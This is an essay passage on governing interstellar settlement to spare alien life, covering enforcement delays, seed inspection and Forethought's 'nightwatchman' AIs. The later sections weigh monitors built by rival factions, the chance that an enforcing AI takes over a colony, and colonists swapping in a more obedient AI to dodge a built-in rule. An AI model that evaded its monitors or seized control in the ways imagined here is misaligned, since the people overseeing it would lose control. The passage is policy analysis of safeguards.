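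*Influencing United Nations Space Governance* describes the UN's rules on permanent settlement and resource use as vague, and says that national laws and bilateral agreements have taken the lead as a result. If this continued, whichever countries could reach other stars would set the rules there.

### Proposals for a faster race

MacAskill calls the likely outcome "seizers keepers", meaning whichever country or company grabs resources first holds them indefinitely. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that even if owners later traded some star systems, the result would still depend heavily on who started with what.

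Forethought's writers expect advanced AI to bring this forward by speeding up research and industry enormously. MacAskill thinks there may be only a few years between people realising that widespread settlement is coming and its beginning. He also stresses the resources closer to home. The Sun gives off more than a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so one country or company that took most of it could outgrow all the others without a war. The race might then be over before any seed left for another star. Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse took up that danger in October 2026, in an article for Forethought titled *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*

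Such a winner would be a singleton by accident. Fear of rivals would not force it to destroy alien life, but people who wanted to protect that life would have no influence over it unless they had secured a promise beforehand.

MacAskill suggests several possible restrictions but doesn't work them out in detail. States could ban large claims, require international approval for them, or agree on limits that take effect only later, for example when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's. New laws could also include a clause that allowed travel beyond the solar system only with international agreement, or only for verified scientific purposes. He thinks advocates could add that clause without much resistance, perhaps partly because, as he says, decision-makers seem to regard rapid expansion within 10 to 30 years as vanishingly unlikely. States that accepted the clause for that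 reason might abandon it as soon as interstellar travel looked profitable.

In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill suggests building international agreement that the Outer Space Treaty already makes such land grabs illegal. If that fails, he suggests working out a better system of allocation in advance. *Space governance*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that seriously delaying settlement could need more international agreement than is feasible, because companies want profits and governments fear that their adversaries will come to dominate space. An especially promising option, it says, is to agree beforehand on how to allocate property and resolve disputes.

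MacAskill says a system of allocation would have to answer questions about nature reserves and contact with alien civilisations, among others, and that he doesn't have good answers. He therefore recommends that new arrangements expire unless their members renew them. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements, and talks on permanent ones started after five years. Other countries joined the United States partly because the first agreements were temporary.

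In an agreement on alien life, an expiry date suits a pause on launches better than a rule protecting living worlds. If the pause lapsed, the factions could still negotiate again as long as nobody had left. But if the rule lapsed after the seeds had gone, a faction could destroy a living world before anyone at home knew it was in danger.

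## Would agreed limits hold once the settlers are out of reach?

Any agreement on alien life would have to hold after its signatories lost touch with the settlers. Sandberg's warning about factions that part without good ground rules concerned wasted resources, but it also applies to worlds with alien life, because nobody can impose a missing rule once contact is lost.

### How late would anyone know?

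Suppose a colony breaks the agreement and starts sending seeds to living worlds. As in the invented race, each of its colonies builds for 27 years, then launches seeds that fly 30 light years at half the speed of light. The nearest enforcers learn of the breach when light from it reaches them, and set out at once at 90% of light speed.

| Distance to the nearest enforcers (light years) | Years until they arrive | How far the rule-breakers have spread | Star systems in that region |
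|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | Not beyond their own system | 1 |
| 100 | 211 | 60 light years | About 2,200 |
| 1,000 | 2,111 | 720 light years | About 3.7 million |

The last column counts every system within range, though the rule-breakers would not yet have reached most of them. Enforcers 10 light years away arrive before the colony has launched anything, while those 1,000 light years away have to search millions of systems.

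Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) also argues for enforcement on the spot, and adds that it isn't clear who would be responsible for punishing a distant violation. Punishment would be difficult and take a lot of resources, and the neighbours might prefer to stay out of it and strengthen their own defences. Forethought also cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a 19th-century ship took to sail from England to Australia. A radio message to the nearest star takes about 17 times as long.

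Some settlers could escape enforcement permanently. In *Outrunning the law*, Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015) consider how law enforcement might pursue criminals in space, and how powerful groups might constrain weaker ones. They assume that people can keep expanding their industry to use whatever new resources they reach. Competing groups would then most likely either flee at a large fraction of the speed of light or expand en masse to claim as much as they could. Any reasonably large group could do either fairly easily.

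Because the universe is expanding, nobody who leaves today can travel farther than roughly 16 billion light years, so pursuers who would need a greater distance to catch the fugitives never will. Sandberg's formula for when a later ship overtakes an earlier one implies that fugitives flying close to the speed of light with a million-year lead escape unless their pursuers are more than one part in 16,000 faster. For living worlds, the delay matters more than this limit, because the fugitives could destroy a great many planets long before anyone caught them.

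### Checks before launch

Rule-breakers are easiest to stop before they leave. Inspectors could compare each seed's instructions and machinery with an agreed design, and the other factions could punish cheats while they were still within reach.

Suppose inspectors spot 99% of tampered seeds. A faction that tampered with 50 would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one through, but the inspectors would almost certainly find others and could halt all of its launches. A faction that tampered with only one would have a 1% chance of success. These odds would strongly deter a faction with something to lose at home, but one that expected to lose the race anyway might accept them, since a single seed could claim an empty galaxy.

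Inspectors can check only the seeds that leave from home. The descendants of those seeds will build millions more in places no inspector can visit, so the inspectors would have to be confident about how seeds would behave after thousands of generations. They would also have to control what instructions a seed could receive, because one that passed every test could get new instructions by radio a year later, unless its design made it ignore them.

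### A rule inside the machine

The factions could build the rule into the AI that runs each seed, so that it refused orders to break the rule but obeyed its operators otherwise. Operators who disliked this could try to build a more obedient AI, and a colony would have decades to do it.

Forethought proposes requiring every seed to carry a separate superintelligent AI, a "nightwatchman", to enforce agreed limits. It would stay strong enough to overrule everyone else in the colony, which would probably mean monitoring large factories and any new AI systems. It would let no seed leave without a copy of itself and would hold back seeds that broke the limits on racing. Otherwise the colonists could govern themselves. The nightwatchman could also enforce contracts between people in different systems, including contracts in which one faction had paid another to spare living planets.

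The proposed code protects property rights and forbids destroying the universe or causing suffering on an astronomical scale. Microbes own nothing and, as far as anyone knows, cannot suffer, so the factions would have to add a rule to protect them. The ban on causing suffering might help intelligent aliens, but it wouldn't obviously stop settlers from killing them quickly.

The nightwatchman would have to be on board from the first seed that could win a race, because colonists might outrun or overpower one that arrived later. It would also have to be extremely reliable. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, to be far below one. If each system had a one in ten trillion chance of failure, there would still be one expected failure across a hundred galaxies the size of ours, with 100 billion systems each.

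Sparing alien life doesn't require anything like that. If one nightwatchman in a thousand failed and the failures stayed local, about a thousandth of the living worlds would be in danger. But a colony without a working nightwatchman could launch seeds without one, and those seeds could take unguarded living worlds elsewhere.

If all the nightwatchmen were identical, a single bug could affect every colony. Forethought suggests using several designs, but concedes that each additional design raises the chance that at least one is flawed. It also says it would probably oppose nightwatchmen without strong guarantees that they would enforce only the narrow code, since a machine able to overrule a colony could also take control of it.

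### Monitors from rival factions

Each seed could instead carry monitors built by several rivals. Suppose there are three, and each independently has a 1% chance of missing a breach and a 1% chance of raising a false alarm. If any one of them can shut the colony down, the chance that all three miss a breach is one in a million, but the chance of a false shutdown is about 3%. If two must agree, the chance of each mistake is about 3 in 10,000. This avoids part of Forethought's trade-off, because a flaw in one design no longer disables the only monitor in a system.

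A monitor that can only send reports home would be too late to save anything. One that can stop the colony needs power over its factories, and the colonists then have to worry that a rival will use that power to cripple them. As a compromise, Jacob Watts, quoted in Jordan Stone's *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* (2026), imagines a distributed system that has little power of its own, deletes all irrelevant information and alerts others who can act. That works only if those others are close enough to act in time.

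Monitoring would also work only if the monitors' makers cared about breaches. During the race they would care, because a colony that mined a living planet might get ahead of theirs. Once there was nothing left to race for, a monitor built only to protect its makers' interests would have no reason to object if a colony killed some microbes.

### Guards and pursuers

A guard station at each world with life would remove the delay and might be able to hold the system, as earlier sections described, but nobody could supervise the guards. At 25 light years, a request for help takes 25 years to arrive, and a relief ship flying at half the speed of light takes another 50. Guards who don't expect a ship in their lifetimes have little reason to fear punishment. If one system in 10,000 has life, the galaxy would need 10 million stations, and the guards at each would be better placed than anyone else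 to take the planet. Intent-aligned AI could replace unreliable human guards, but it would obey whoever commanded the station.

Enforcers could also settle the nearby systems first. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a mass expansion could prevent others from escaping. In the invented race, an enforcer has to be within about 13 light years of a rule-breaking colony to reach it before its first launch. About 20 systems lie within that distance of the Sun, so policing the whole galaxy this way would take some five billion bases. The enforcers would then have won the settlement race themselves, and whether alien life survived would depend on what they wanted.

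Enforcers with much faster ships than everyone else might need fewer bases, since nearby systems would supply energy for launches, but Sandberg's calculations suggest that they would soon lose this speed advantage. The radius of the region a group has to harvest grows only with the cube root of the energy each seed needs, so settlers can reach the practical speed limit without harvesting very much. Fugitives could do the same, and nobody can overtake a fugitive already flying at that limit.

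### What one defector could do

Suppose every faction keeps the agreement except one, which launches a single seed with instructions to use everything. If defence is easier than attack, the seed's descendants can take only systems that nobody holds. They would find few living worlds to destroy if loyal settlers guarded them all. If the loyal settlers had stayed out of living systems altogether, all 10 million would be open to the seed's descendants, who could reach the farthest within a few hundred thousand years. If nobody else had reached the galaxy, they could take everything. A pause on launches would therefore leave the most for a defector to take, because it keeps the law-abiding factions at home.

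Once the defectors held a few star systems, the same advantage would protect them while they kept launching seeds. Forethought similarly argues that neighbours might be powerless to stop a civilisation that created enormous suffering.

If attack is easier than defence, no guard station is safe, and the defectors could take planets that others had protected for a million years. But the other factions could also destroy the defectors' first colony if they found it early, so the distance to the nearest enforcers would matter even more than if defence were easier.

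### Stone's case against setting out

For some weapons, it would make no difference who held which system. Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) lists ten dangers that could end a civilisation spanning a galaxy. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would destroy everything it reached. Stone guessed that it had a 50% chance of being possible and would certainly be fatal. Stone also estimated that self-copying machines built to hunt down life are certainly possible and would have a 75% chance of ending such a civilisation. Vacuum decay would kill even aliens who had never heard of us, so it is a danger to alien life even if every settler follows the rule about living planets.

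Stone's main argument is that if each settled system has some chance of starting such a catastrophe, the total chance grows with the number of systems and with time. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom the 2026 sequel quotes, says that a civilisation with 100 billion settled systems would go through 100 billion centuries of this risk in every century. If each system had a one-in-a-trillion chance per century, there would be a 95% chance of a catastrophe within 3,000 years. Stone concluded that an extremely effective system of government might have to be in place before anyone left.

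The arithmetic assumes that the chance stays above some minimum and that the systems behave independently. If the chance halved every century in this example, the total danger over all time would be only about 18%. In the sequel, Stone says that if the same program ran every star system, the systems would all do roughly the same thing, and the chance of catastrophe would be close to either zero or one. Stone also thinks the danger could be much smaller if advanced civilisations come to agree about morality, since they need only agree not to risk destroying everything.

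Others have questioned whether the catastrophes are possible or preventable. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that anyone could deliberately trigger vacuum decay, even with the most advanced technology. It also quotes Avi Parrack, who thinks that with a strong science of intelligence, people could build capable enforcement systems whose restraint could be verified. Stone assumed in the 2025 post that destructive weapons would eventually defeat any defence, but by 2026 thought that basic physics favoured the defender. Stone's confidence that these dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation now varies between 20% and 70% "depending on the day".

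The sequel considers limiting how much anyone may own, so that nobody has the energy to cause a catastrophe, and giving one enforcer more than everyone else. But small owners might pool their resources, and the enforcer would have to spread out to respond quickly while keeping enough power in one place to win. The plan would also do little to protect a living planet, because killing one takes far less energy than the catastrophes it is meant to prevent. A colony collecting a millionth of a Sun-like star's light could gather enough energy in about four months to boil away Earth's oceans.

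Stone also considers leaving enforcement to neighbours, who would all have reason to stop someone from destroying the galaxy. They would have much less reason to stop someone from mining a planet of microbes, because the mining would not harm them. Stone thinks enforcement by neighbours would probably often fail even against galactic catastrophes, because a few of the billions of civilisations would decide the limit was foolish.

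The surest safeguard would be to ban everyone from leaving. Those who wanted to go would see the ban as tyranny, and the government would see every secret launch as an irreversible threat. Stone rejects staying at home permanently because it would give up almost all the good a larger civilisation could do. But people might stop wanting to spread, which Stone compares to the decision not to mine Antarctica.

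### A rule that nobody can correct

Even a seed that always obeys its rule can destroy life if the rule defines life poorly. NASA scientists often use a working definition of life as "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". Some microbes beneath Earth's seabed seem to divide only once in centuries, so a colony that watched similar organisms for 40 years might see none of them reproduce or evolve. Self-copying machines left behind by an extinct civilisation might evolve without being chemical systems in the usual sense. A rule built on this definition could leave both the organisms and the machines unprotected.

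A distant seed couldn't wait for advice when it found something strange, but people at home could still send a correction when they learned that the rule was wrong. If the frontier is 1,000 light years away and moving at 34% of light speed when they send it, the message takes about 1,500 years to catch up. By then the settled region has grown to about three and a half times its volume when the message was sent. If the frontier moves at 99% of light speed, the message takes 100,000 years. Eventually, Forethought notes, the expansion of the universe will put distant settlements beyond the reach of any message.

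Making the rule easy to change would create a different problem. Forethought warns that rogue actors would rewrite a code that was too easy to change and get around one that was too narrow, but that a code that was too broad and too hard to update could block moral progress. For alien life, a rule that permits too much is worse than one that forbids too much. If the rule spares lifeless worlds by mistake, settlers can use them later, but nobody can undo the destruction of something that turns out to be alive. This favours a broad rule that the factions can easily tighten but can loosen only with nearly everyone's consent.

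A broad rule can still have results its makers would regret. Suppose guards are watching a planet whose inhabitants have cities but no telescopes, and an asteroid is heading towards it. A strict rule to leave the planet untouched would forbid the guards from pushing the asteroid aside. An exception for rescues would let them save the inhabitants, but it would give a faction that wanted the planet a reason to claim the inhabitants needed rescuing.

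Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off after every reachable system has been settled, ideally once the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another. That might suit a rule against racing, but it would leave living planets unprotected just as settlers with nowhere left to go start using their own systems more thoroughly. A living planet will need protection for as long as anything lives there.

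### Civilisations outside any agreement

A human agreement would not bind expanding civilisations from elsewhere in the universe, and nobody knows whether any exist. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that civilisations in millions of galaxies could have reached us by now with methods like those in their plan. None seems to have done so, which suggests that such civilisations are rare or that few of them try. Hanson and colleagues estimate that we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

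Sparing alien life would lose humanity very little space to distant civilisations. Suppose another civilisation starts at the same time as ours, some distance away, and the two spread towards each other. If humans are 1% slower because they spare alien life, the meeting point is half a per cent closer to home. With neighbours on every side, humanity ends up with about 1.5% less space. Being 1% slower does far more harm against human rivals, who start side by side, so the faster one keeps reaching new territory first, whereas distant civilisations meet head-on after most of the settling is over.

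A civilisation would lose far more by staying at home than by going slightly slower. Sandberg considers how far it should aim if others appear at random. Nearby regions are likely to be unclaimed but small, and others will probably have taken distant regions before the seeds it sends arrive, so the best targets are about as far away as the typical distance between civilisations. If civilisations are rare enough, the expansion of the universe keeps them from ever meeting, so there is no need to hurry.

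Other expanding civilisations might also take the planets that humans had spared. They could easily reach living systems near the border that humans had left unsettled. If defence is easier than attack, a guard station could keep them out of other spared systems. Humans could also trade for the planets if the newcomers wanted something humans had.

In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Maxime Riché asks how much it matters whether humans settle space at all. Riché proposes testing the hypotheses that other civilisations would eventually claim most of the same resources if humans didn't, and that a human civilisation would do about as much good with them as the others would. If both are true, improving how humans would settle space matters much more than making it more likely that they do.

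Part of the case for crowded space comes from evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it would be evidence for. On this view, your choice is evidence about what exact copies of you elsewhere choose. If more copies exist in universes with many civilisations, your choice has more influence there, so you might act as if space were crowded even if you think it probably isn't. People who reject this reasoning have less reason to accept the first hypothesis. MacAskill, whom Riché quotes, thought one could reasonably assign a 90% chance to aliens settling the systems we would otherwise settle. Ord replied that he thought we were more likely to be alone in the part of the universe we can affect.

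A human faction might excuse taking a living planet by saying that somebody else will take it otherwise. But if nobody else would arrive for 200 million years, sparing the planet would give its inhabitants about a third as long as animals have existed on Earth, and they might use that time to become a civilisation that could defend itself. The newcomers might also be kinder than we are. Riché collects arguments on both sides. Humans seem unusually compassionate among Earth's animals, but they also run factory farms and are probably biased towards thinking well of themselves. Riché starts by assuming, only for the sake of argument, that humans are nothing special.

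Fear of aliens could damage the agreement long before any arrived. Stone thinks that if aliens exist, cautious strategies become less workable and the pressure to expand quickly increases. A faction that wanted to abandon restraint could claim to have seen a threat. The other factions could check the claim, because a region transformed by a civilisation would probably look different through anyone's telescope. A civilisation that set out from a billion light years away at 99% of the speed of light would arrive about ten million years after its departure became visible. The factions could therefore agree to keep the rule until several of them had seen the same thing, and they would still have millions of years to decide whether to change it.
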